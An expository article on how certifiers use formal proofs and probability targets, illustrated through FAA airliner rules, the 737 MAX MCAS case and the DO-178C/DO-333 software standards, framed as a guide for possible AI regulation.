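# Formal proofs and probability targets in safety certification, and which an AI regulator could adopt

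## Two kinds of evidence a certifier can ask for

Safety certification is the procedure by which an authority decides that a hazardous product, such as an airliner, a railway signalling computer or a reactor's shutdown system, is safe enough to use. Much of the evidence comes from inspection, testing and engineering judgement, but for some of the most dangerous products certifiers have also accepted two more exact kinds. One is a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a model or program satisfies a precise specification in every case the model covers. The other is a calculation that the product meets a probability target, an upper limit on how often a given failure or accident may happen, per hour, per year or per demand. Researchers have proposed using both for general-purpose AI. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what each kind of evidence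 established in the industries that used it first.

### Rules, applicants and credit

NASA's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003) defines certification as legal recognition by the authority that a product complies with the requirements. It involves a regulator, an applicant who wants the certificate, a standard or guidance document on how to show compliance, and the evidence.

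For American airliners, the legal requirement for aircraft systems is one section of the federal regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to meet it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that relies on standards from industry bodies. Neither the guidance nor the standards have the force of law. A manufacturer may propose a different method, and the FAA may ask for more if it learns that following the guidance would not satisfy the regulation.

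Certification credit is a certifier's agreement that a piece of evidence satisfies a named objective and so replaces other evidence. Without credit, an applicant who produces a proof or a calculation must still produce the other evidence. Some aircraft systems, for example, already undergo an evaluation under a more specific rule. The FAA lets the applicant count that evaluation towards the general rule too, without a second analysis, if the applicant justifies the substitution and the certification office approves it.

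### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

The two kinds of evidence suit different problems. A random failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, such as a hydraulic seal that gives way after some thousands of hours, and engineers can estimate its rate from records. A design error is a mistake in requirements, design or code, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. For example, a program might divide by zero every time two sensor readings match exactly. Under the FAA's definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

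Software has only the second problem, because it does not wear out and its faults are present from the first day. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that it still makes sense to ask how often a program fails, because its inputs arrive more or less at random and so its failures do too. They call software reliability meaningless only in the sense that a program either meets its specification or does not.

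### What a proof covers

A typical formal proof might show that a controller never issues a certain command unless two of its modules agree. The result holds for every sequence of inputs the model allows, including ones no tester would think to try. Testing cannot match this, because a test of software tells us less than a test of a physical object. If a beam carries ten tonnes, we can infer that it will carry nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one.

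A formal proof covers only what its model describes. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, splits the case that a program is dependable into two arguments. The first is that the code meets its specification, which describes the program's behaviour at its inputs and outputs. This argument can be entirely formal. The second is that a program meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement, which is the effect people want in the world. This argument rests on facts about the program's surroundings that experts in the field have to confirm, so mathematics alone usually cannot complete it.

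The committee's example is the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was under compression, which its designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed in heavy wind, aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and hit an embankment. One pilot died. The software met its specification, but the specification did not capture the need for a system that blocked reverse thrust only in the air. A formal proof that the software met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the overrun.

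In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini added a second worry, that the proof itself may contain a mistake. An assessor who learns that a proof was faulty learns nothing about the program's true failure rate, which might be very low or very high. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce this problem, but expected the mismatch between model and world to remain. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

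### What a probability covers

A probability target concerns an outcome in the world. The best-known example is the limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Such a limit is attractive because people can understand it without a written specification of correct behaviour. It is difficult to show that a product meets it. Engineers rarely observe such failures, so they compute the rate from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how the parts fail together.

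Butler and Finelli worked through a case that shows how much hangs on those assumptions. Three separately written versions of a program run side by side, and a voting device takes the majority answer, so the system fails only if two or more versions err on the same input. Let each version err with probability p on any one run. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failure on that run is

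3p^2 − 2p^3, or very nearly 3p^2.

If p is one in a million, this comes to 3 × 10^-12. At one run per second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the same three programs could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. That upper limit is about six orders of magnitude higher than the probability with independence.

Failures of redundant hardware can often be treated as independent, because engineers can put the units in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from each other. The FAA still counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

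### How long a test would have to run

The obvious way round all this is to run the finished system and count. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate r per hour. Cut a test of T hours into n short slices, each with a chance rT/n of a failure. The chance that every slice passes cleanly is (1 − rT/n)^n, and as the slices get shorter this approaches

e^(−rT).

A system with a true failure rate of r has a chance of e^(−rT) of running for T hours without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. A rate of 10^-9 per hour therefore requires a failure-free test of 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 342,000 years. At 99% confidence, the factor rises from 3 to 4.6 and the test lasts about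 525,000 years. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, applied the same formula to a target a thousand times looser, one failure in a million hours, and got 342 years.

The constant rate is a defensible simplification. If each input has the same small chance p of hitting a fault, and K inputs arrive per hour, then r is K times p. If p drifted over time, testers would need even more data, as Butler and Finelli point out. Their target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, was stricter than the one above. A tester with one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten.

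Testing would still take too long if testers repaired each fault as it appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six experimental programs. In the first, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over six rounds of debugging. A flight computer handling ten inputs a second would need about 3 × 10^-15. If the trend continued to that level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that improvement slows so sharply because testers find the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and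 the only way to resolve that doubt is another long run without failures.

One exception is a system that receives one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which would take only about 1.3 years to test to the same standard. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time for them. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had eased the statistical problem, but they now doubted the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is right.

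### Redundancy and prior belief

Since nobody can test a single program for long enough, designers have hoped to multiply together the modest figures for several versions, as in the three-version example. This method fails if programmers make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this in an experiment, described by Butler and Finelli, that ran 27 versions of one program on a million input cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's program is more likely to fail on it too. Using diverse versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying the figures would suggest.

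A good test record can't justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose a single version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, over 300 times lower than the true rate. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs, but that no feasible experiment can confirm it at the failure rates that matter.

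That leaves what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For one who starts from something close to ignorance, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will survive a further s hours is

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving a further million. A stronger starting belief could fill this gap, but the test would then add little. In one worked example, the requirement was even odds of surviving a million hours, and the test lasted 1,000 hours. The assessor had to start with a 46% belief that the system would last the million hours, which the test raised to the required 50%.

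A strong prior belief would have to come from other evidence, such as the record of the developer's methods. But even a perfect record also gives limited confidence. If the assessor began with no opinion of a method and it has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. Combining the track record with the clean test helps, though Littlewood and Strigini found no dramatic improvement.

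The goal of a proof, like that of careful programming, is a program with no faults. A proof therefore supports what Littlewood and Strigini call a probability of perfection, but it doesn't directly support any particular failure rate above zero. An assessor may be 99% sure that a program is faultless, but if it does have a fault, the proof puts no limit on how often it fails.

### Certifying without a measurement

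Butler and Finelli considered relaxing the requirement until tests can reach it, or giving up measuring, and liked neither option, but certifiers have used both. Draft British nuclear guidelines from 1991, for example, never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can manage.

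The second option is development assurance, which is confidence drawn from how rigorously people specified, built, reviewed and tested a system. For example, tests of the most critical aircraft software must exercise every logical condition in the code. Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticized aviation's use of this approach. In their reading, the software standard amounted to requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could demonstrate it, and certifying by some other, insufficient method. The National Research Council committee likewise found no scientific basis for claims that a demanding process by itself yields fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

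Littlewood and Strigini report that by 2011 some practitioners they respected wanted no probabilities for design errors, regarding them as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others were citing the 1993 argument in defence of the practice it had attacked. Their answer to both groups, which is hard to refute, was that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it will lead to fewer accidents. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical ceiling for software, since what an assessor can support varies with the system and the evidence.

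A safety case is one way to combine such mixed evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), who want AI developers to adopt safety cases, define one in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a radiotherapy machine, the argument might start with the goal of not harming patients, move to the claim that the beam never exceeds a stated intensity, and support that claim with a mechanical interlock and tests of it. A safety case can include both proofs and failure rates, but both place demands on the system's design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that formal verification is workable only on a system built to suit it, and that accurate reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting components with simple failure behaviour.

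Certifying bodies differ on four points: what they demand; what the proof or number replaces, if anything; what it does not cover; and who checks it. At Warsaw, for example, the specification did not cover the behaviour of a wet runway. Checkers range from manufacturers who certify themselves to licensed independent bodies. The National Research Council committee wanted every certificate to name who is accountable for the failure if the claim proves wrong.

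## Airliner systems and the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours

The limit of 10^-9 failures per flight hour applies to an airliner's systems, such as its flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power. It came from British calculations for Concorde, and the FAA recounts its history in an appendix to the current guidance.

### From Concorde to 10^-9

In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. It estimated that roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It therefore reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.

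That limit covered all the dangerous failures together. While certifying Concorde, the Authority found that analysing every hazard to check the total was onerous and somewhat impractical. For its general airworthiness requirements, it therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

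The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure since. Because the limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, engineers working on the brakes can meet theirs without knowing what the autopilot team has found. But the total risk depends on the number of such conditions, which the British assumed to be a hundred. If an aircraft had 300, all exactly at the limit, the total would be 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times what the British intended.

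The FAA also defines the limit in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. If a fleet flies 100 million hours in total, a single condition at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, which fits the definition. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of ten accidents.

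### Severity sets the limit

An applicant first lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and classifies them by their effects. The FAA calls these effects failure conditions. One example is the loss of all braking, whatever the cause. The worse the effect, the lower the probability the FAA allows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
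|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10^-3 or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
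| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

The probability is an average per flight hour, which the applicant calculates by dividing the chance of the failure condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours. If a failure matters only during one phase, such as landing, the applicant may not lower the figure by averaging the risk over the cruise.

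Each limit is qualified by the words "on the order of". The FAA accepts a calculated result up to twice the limit for a remote condition and up to three times the limit for the two stricter grades, so a result of 3 × 10^-9 can meet the 10^-9 limit. It may allow more in individual cases. The FAA explains that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates.

Data on operating conditions can be worse. The guidance lists probabilities that applicants may use without further justification, including two for the chance that a flight meets conditions requiring a stall warning. The figure from in-service observation is one in a hundred flights, and the figure from a Dutch research centre's study for the FAA is four in a million. The choice between them could change the result of a calculation by a factor of 2,500.

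### The ban on single failures

A second requirement, which doesn't depend on any data, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one component or connection can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive it. A valve with a failure rate of 10^-12 per hour would be within the numerical limit by a factor of a thousand, but the FAA would still reject a design in which that valve alone could bring down the aircraft.

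An applicant may exempt a failure from the ban on catastrophic single failures only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen, and may not use a probability calculation to argue the point. The ban also protects against bad data. If an engineer has underestimated a part's failure rate a thousandfold, an aircraft with a backup will probably still survive when the part fails.

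The FAA accidentally dropped the ban from the general regulation in 1970, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised these requirements. Manufacturers continued to follow the ban, and separate rules applied it to flight controls and engines. The FAA restored it to the general regulation in 2024.

### Two channels and a shared cause

To calculate the probability of a catastrophic condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of component failures that would produce it. Take a function with two channels, either of which is enough to keep it working. Each channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and the flight lasts one hour. The function is lost only if both channels fail, and if the failures are independent the probability is

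10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10.

This is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as fluid leaking onto two neighbouring boxes. The tree gains a second branch, and the probability becomes

(0.01 × 10^-5) + (0.99 × 10^-5)^2 ≈ 10^-7.

The design's failure rate is now a hundred times the limit, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause. If each channel were ten times more reliable and the shared portion stayed at 1%, the total would be 10^-8 per flight hour, still ten times the limit.

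For the original channels to meet the 10^-9 limit, shared causes could account for no more than about one failure in 10,000. Nobody could establish such a small share from records. At 10^-5 failures per hour, a channel would have to run for a billion hours to produce 10,000 failures, so collecting the evidence is as impractical as testing the 10^-9 limit directly.

The FAA therefore relies on a search for shared causes. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also consider outside threats, such as fire, lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres, and mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several channels. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so a shared cause that disables both channels falls under the ban. The applicant has to design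 it out even if its calculated probability is low.

The 10^-10 result is therefore only as reliable as this search. Engineers judge that they have found every important connection between the channels, but the fault tree does not include the probability that they missed one.

### What the number leaves out

The FAA applies its probability values only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and does not present them as goals or expectations for the accident rate. An applicant whose calculations meet 10^-9 has not met the requirement if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA intends calculations to supplement engineering judgement, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient for a catastrophic condition.

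The probability calculation leaves out some dangers. It excludes sabotage, and separate rules cover engine rotors that burst through their casings. For emergency exits and lighting, the FAA could not define realistic scenarios for calculating a probability, because an evacuation can start in too many ways, so it asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

The most important omission is pilot error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to it, yet many systems are safe only if the pilots notice a failure and respond correctly. If the warning signs are recognizable and the response does not overload the crew, the applicant may assume the pilots will respond correctly, which in effect sets their chance of failing to respond to zero in the calculation.

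An example shows how large this omission can be. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft is lost unless the pilots react correctly. If one crew in a thousand reacts incorrectly, the probability of losing the aircraft is 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, crews could react incorrectly to no more than one in 10,000 sensor failures, even though they may never have seen the problem before.

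### Design errors and the Level A table

The probability calculations also exclude design errors. The failure rates in a fault tree describe physical components in mid-life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. A mistake in a requirement or a line of code has no such rate. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally found such mistakes through exhaustive testing, which still works for simple equipment. It is impossible or impractical for complex systems because they have too many states to test.

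The FAA accepts development assurance for these systems. The more severe the effects of a failure would be, the more rigorous the specification, review and testing must be. For software, the FAA accepts the guidelines in DO-178C, an industry standard. Its strictest grade, Level A, applies to software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition.

The severity of a failure condition determines two separate requirements. For a catastrophic condition, engineers must calculate that random failures will cause it at most 10^-9 times per flight hour, and they must develop the software involved under the strictest process, Level A. Completing that process earns certification credit towards the requirement to deal with design errors, but it doesn't give engineers a failure rate to enter in the fault tree. A widely copied table wrongly lists Level A beside "10^-9 per hour", as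 if software developed to that level failed no more than once in a billion hours.

In the two-channel example, if both channels run the same program, a coding error can stop both at once, yet a fault tree of hardware failures would still show 10^-10. The FAA lists errors in requirements and design among the possible common causes, so the applicant has to consider them, but the calculation does not measure them.

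### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX tested how the parts of this regime work together. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Both involved a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, explains its origin in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two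 angle sensors gave a high reading. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

One faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing's classification of the hazard determined whether that was acceptable. For normal flight, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", even if MCAS moved the tail as far as it could. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to act at low speeds too. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

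The present scale allows a major condition to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to major conditions. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, a design that could fail because of one sensor would have been unacceptable, however unlikely that failure was.

#### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

The rating rested on four assumptions, which Boeing used for the flight controls of all its models and which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

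- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the memorized emergency procedure for the failure, which for a runaway tail surface includes switching off its electric motor.

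Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single problem with a fairly clear cause that Boeing had tested.

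Three crews met the failure in service, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, the crew had the same false reading, eventually switched off the motor and continued the flight, trimming the aircraft by hand. The crew on the accident flight countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

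NTSB investigators concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Three crews are too few to estimate a rate of human error, but two of the three flights crashed in a situation that the safety assessment had treated as manageable.

#### What the investigations found

The NTSB faulted both the FAA's guidance and Boeing's use of it. The guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots but gave no clear direction on how simultaneous alerts might affect those pilots. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including better methods for checking such assumptions.

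The FAA also asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA needed to update its guidance on how quickly pilots recognize and react to failures. The panel also wanted designers to remove hazards where possible instead of relying on pilots to deal with them.

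Because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing did not have to reassess parts that the changes left unaffected. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. Reuters quoted the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents.

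The failure also involved the people doing the checking. Manufacturers write the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews them but delegates some of the certification work to the manufacturer's own staff. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), a review panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly, and found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did delegated work. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes a plan to downplay MCAS.

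In its own review, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues. Neither issue involved a component failing more often than calculated. The problem began earlier, when people judged how serious the hazard was, and a more precise failure probability for the sensor would not have changed that judgment.

The wider regime still has a good safety record. Christopher Hart, the panel's chair, wrote in his letter introducing its findings that the recent worldwide rate was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA defends its numerical limits by pointing to the safety of aircraft in service. But that record reflects the numerical limits, the ban on single failures, development assurance, pilot training and maintenance together, so it can't show how much the 10^-9 limit contributes.

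### The 2024 rules

The revised regulation took effect on 26 September 2024. It puts the ban on single failures back into the general rule and adds the hazardous category, which manufacturers already used. Its main change concerns hidden failures, which nobody detects when they occur. An aircraft can fly for months with a failed backup, and one more failure would then cause a disaster.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for the new rule, gives the example of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in 1991. The aircraft had taken off with an undetected contaminated valve in the system that controls reverse thrust. A short circuit then combined with the bad valve to deploy a thrust reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The remedy was a third lock, so that the same accident would take three failures instead of two.

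Under the FAA's new rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise keep the time they go unnoticed to a minimum. They are exempt if the system would still meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with the hidden failure already present. Where two failures could cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three further things:

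- Adding more protection against faults is impractical.
- Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining failures that would cause the catastrophe have a combined probability of no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

These limits apply in addition to the 10^-9 limit. If a pair of failures only just met these limits, the probability of both occurring would be 10^-3 × 10^-5 = 10^-8 per hour, which is ten times too high, so at least one of the two has to be well below its limit.

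A worked example in the FAA's guidance shows why the average was not enough. It considers a flight of 2.5 hours and seven combinations of failures that could each cause the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per hour, so the design meets the old limit. But in one combination, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, the chance that it is present is

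4 × 10^-6 × 1,000 = 4 × 10^-3.

This is four times the new limit. Up to four aircraft in a thousand could be flying with the hidden failure, and in each of them one more failure, with a probability of 10^-7 per hour, would cause the catastrophe. This risk is not visible in the average, which also includes the healthy aircraft. Checking every 250 hours would bring this combination within the limit. A second combination also fails to comply. Its hidden failure is rare, but once it is present, the other failure occurs too often, at 2 × 10^-5 per hour.

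The FAA had proposed to apply the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would burden systems with several layers of backup, and other commenters wanted the American rule to match the European one. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance, as one acceptable way to comply. The FAA expected the final rule to cost manufacturers little or nothing, because European regulators had already adopted similar requirements in 2020.

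A calculated failure rate assumes that someone does the maintenance. Operators must now also carry out the inspections that the safety assessment depends on, which are listed in a mandatory section of the maintenance instructions. The FAA cites the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000, which killed 88 people after a poorly lubricated part of the tail mechanism wore out.

For jammed flight controls, the FAA replaced a probability target with an assumption of failure. Manufacturers could previously argue that a jam was extremely improbable, but they generally could not show it. They must now assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land safely. If the jam occurs just before touchdown, when there is no time to recover, they must instead reduce the risk as far as practical.

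The changes for pilots are more modest. Aircraft systems must now give crews information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act. The FAA's new guidance, issued to carry out an instruction from Congress, asks applicants to document pilot response times, verify that pilots will recognize each warning, consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If pilots cannot be relied on to respond in time, the manufacturer should change the system or the task. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate crew error numerically, so the severity rating of a hazard like MCAS depends on expert judgement about how pilots will behave.

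## Aircraft software and credit for formal proof under DO-333

Manufacturers usually guard against design errors in an airliner's software by following the industry standard DO-178C. *Relation to safety standards*, by the tool maker AbsInt, quotes the standard's aim as "an acceptable level of confidence" that the software complies with airworthiness requirements. Most of the evidence comes from reviews and tests. DO-333, a supplement from December 2011, lets a formal proof replace some of this evidence.

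### Levels, objectives and tests

DO-178C gives developers a list of objectives to meet but lets them choose how to write the software. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which is based on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. The counts below come from RTI, which sells communications software for aircraft.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
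|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No structural requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No structural requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but it requires an independent check for six times as many.

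Developers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements and an architecture, and then into source code. A compiler translates the source code into executable object code, the binary program that runs on the aircraft. At each step, someone checks the output against the input, mostly by review and analysis for the earlier steps and by testing for the executable object code.

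A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift, deploy on touchdown. A corresponding low-level requirement might be that one function returns "deploy" when the pilot has armed the spoilers and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. Engineers write tests from such requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code those tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code should not be there.

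At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The spoiler rule's three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. The function should return "deploy" when the spoilers are armed, the wheels are spinning and the gear is uncompressed. Disarming the spoilers should change that result, and so should stopping the wheels instead. With the spoilers armed and the wheels stopped, compressing the gear should change the result back to "deploy".

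In *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. They also report that nobody had attributed a fatality to wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous edition, DO-178B, came out in 1992.

That record concerns the code and does not show whether the requirements were right. According to Joyce (2011), *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, DO-178B is not a safety standard. Developers take the system's requirements as given, including its safety requirements, and show that the software implements them correctly. The A320 software at Warsaw met its specification, so it would have passed that check.

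### An exception each applicant had to argue for

The FAA recognized DO-178B in a January 1993 advisory circular. The standard mentioned formal methods only briefly, as an "alternate method", and many of its objectives explicitly called for tests. An applicant who wanted to use a proof instead had to persuade the certifier from scratch. Airbus did so for the A380, but Joyce reports that this was apparently not easy. Other companies complained to the standards bodies that there were no written, objective criteria for judging a formal proof.

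A joint American and European committee began revising the standard in 2005 and assigned formal methods to a sub-group. The sub-group's members came from the FAA, its European counterpart, NASA and manufacturers including Airbus, Dassault and Rockwell Collins. Joyce, a member, also cites growing discomfort with the limits of testing as aircraft software became more complex. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) attributed the strain on certification mainly to increasing interaction and integration among aircraft systems.

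The resulting supplement, DO-333, adapts the objectives of DO-178C so that formal analysis can satisfy many of them. Applicants may use formal analysis for a handful of objectives or as their main evidence. Later editions of the FAA's circular recognize DO-178C together with its supplements, so an applicant has to argue only that a particular proof meets the conditions, and no longer that proof is admissible in principle.

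### The conditions for credit

A proof often starts from a low-level requirement written as a contract, which states what must be true of a function's inputs and what the function must guarantee about its output. For example, a function might limit a rudder command x, a whole number of degrees, to 25 degrees either way. Its contract guarantees an output from −25 to 25. The code returns 25 if x is above 25, −25 if x is below −25, and x otherwise.

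The proof tool works backwards from the guarantee along each path through the code. It arrives at three statements to prove:

- 25 lies within the range.
- −25 lies within the range.
- Any x that is neither above 25 nor below −25 lies within the range.

All three are true, so the function keeps its contract for every input.

Brown, Delseny and other members of the sub-group described the conditions for using such a result while the supplement was still a draft. Their paper, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. A sound method may still fail to prove a property that is true.

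Abstract interpretation, which calculates a safe approximation of what a program can do, shows the difference. Suppose a program adds two sensor readings and stores the sum in a variable that can hold values up to 32,767. If each reading lies between 0 and 15,000, the sum is at most 30,000, and the tool can prove that the variable never overflows. If the readings can reach 20,000, the calculated maximum is 40,000, and the tool raises an alarm. That alarm could be false if one reading always fell as the other rose, because the two separate ranges do not capture that relationship. Engineers have to spend time checking false alarms, but an unsound tool could miss a real overflow.

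The proof also depends on the figure of 15,000. A damaged sensor might return 25,000, and then the proof would no longer apply. Applicants must describe and justify every assumption of this kind.

If engineers translate an ordinary-language requirement into mathematics, they must show that the translation is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the original. Joyce's example is a power supply with three inputs, x, y and z. One model that leaves out y implies that once z has switched the power off, it stays off until x arrives. This is false, because y can also switch it on. A conservative model without y would have to allow for the power coming on unexpectedly. Joyce worried that nobody had settled what would count as acceptable evidence that a model is conservative or that a tool is sound.

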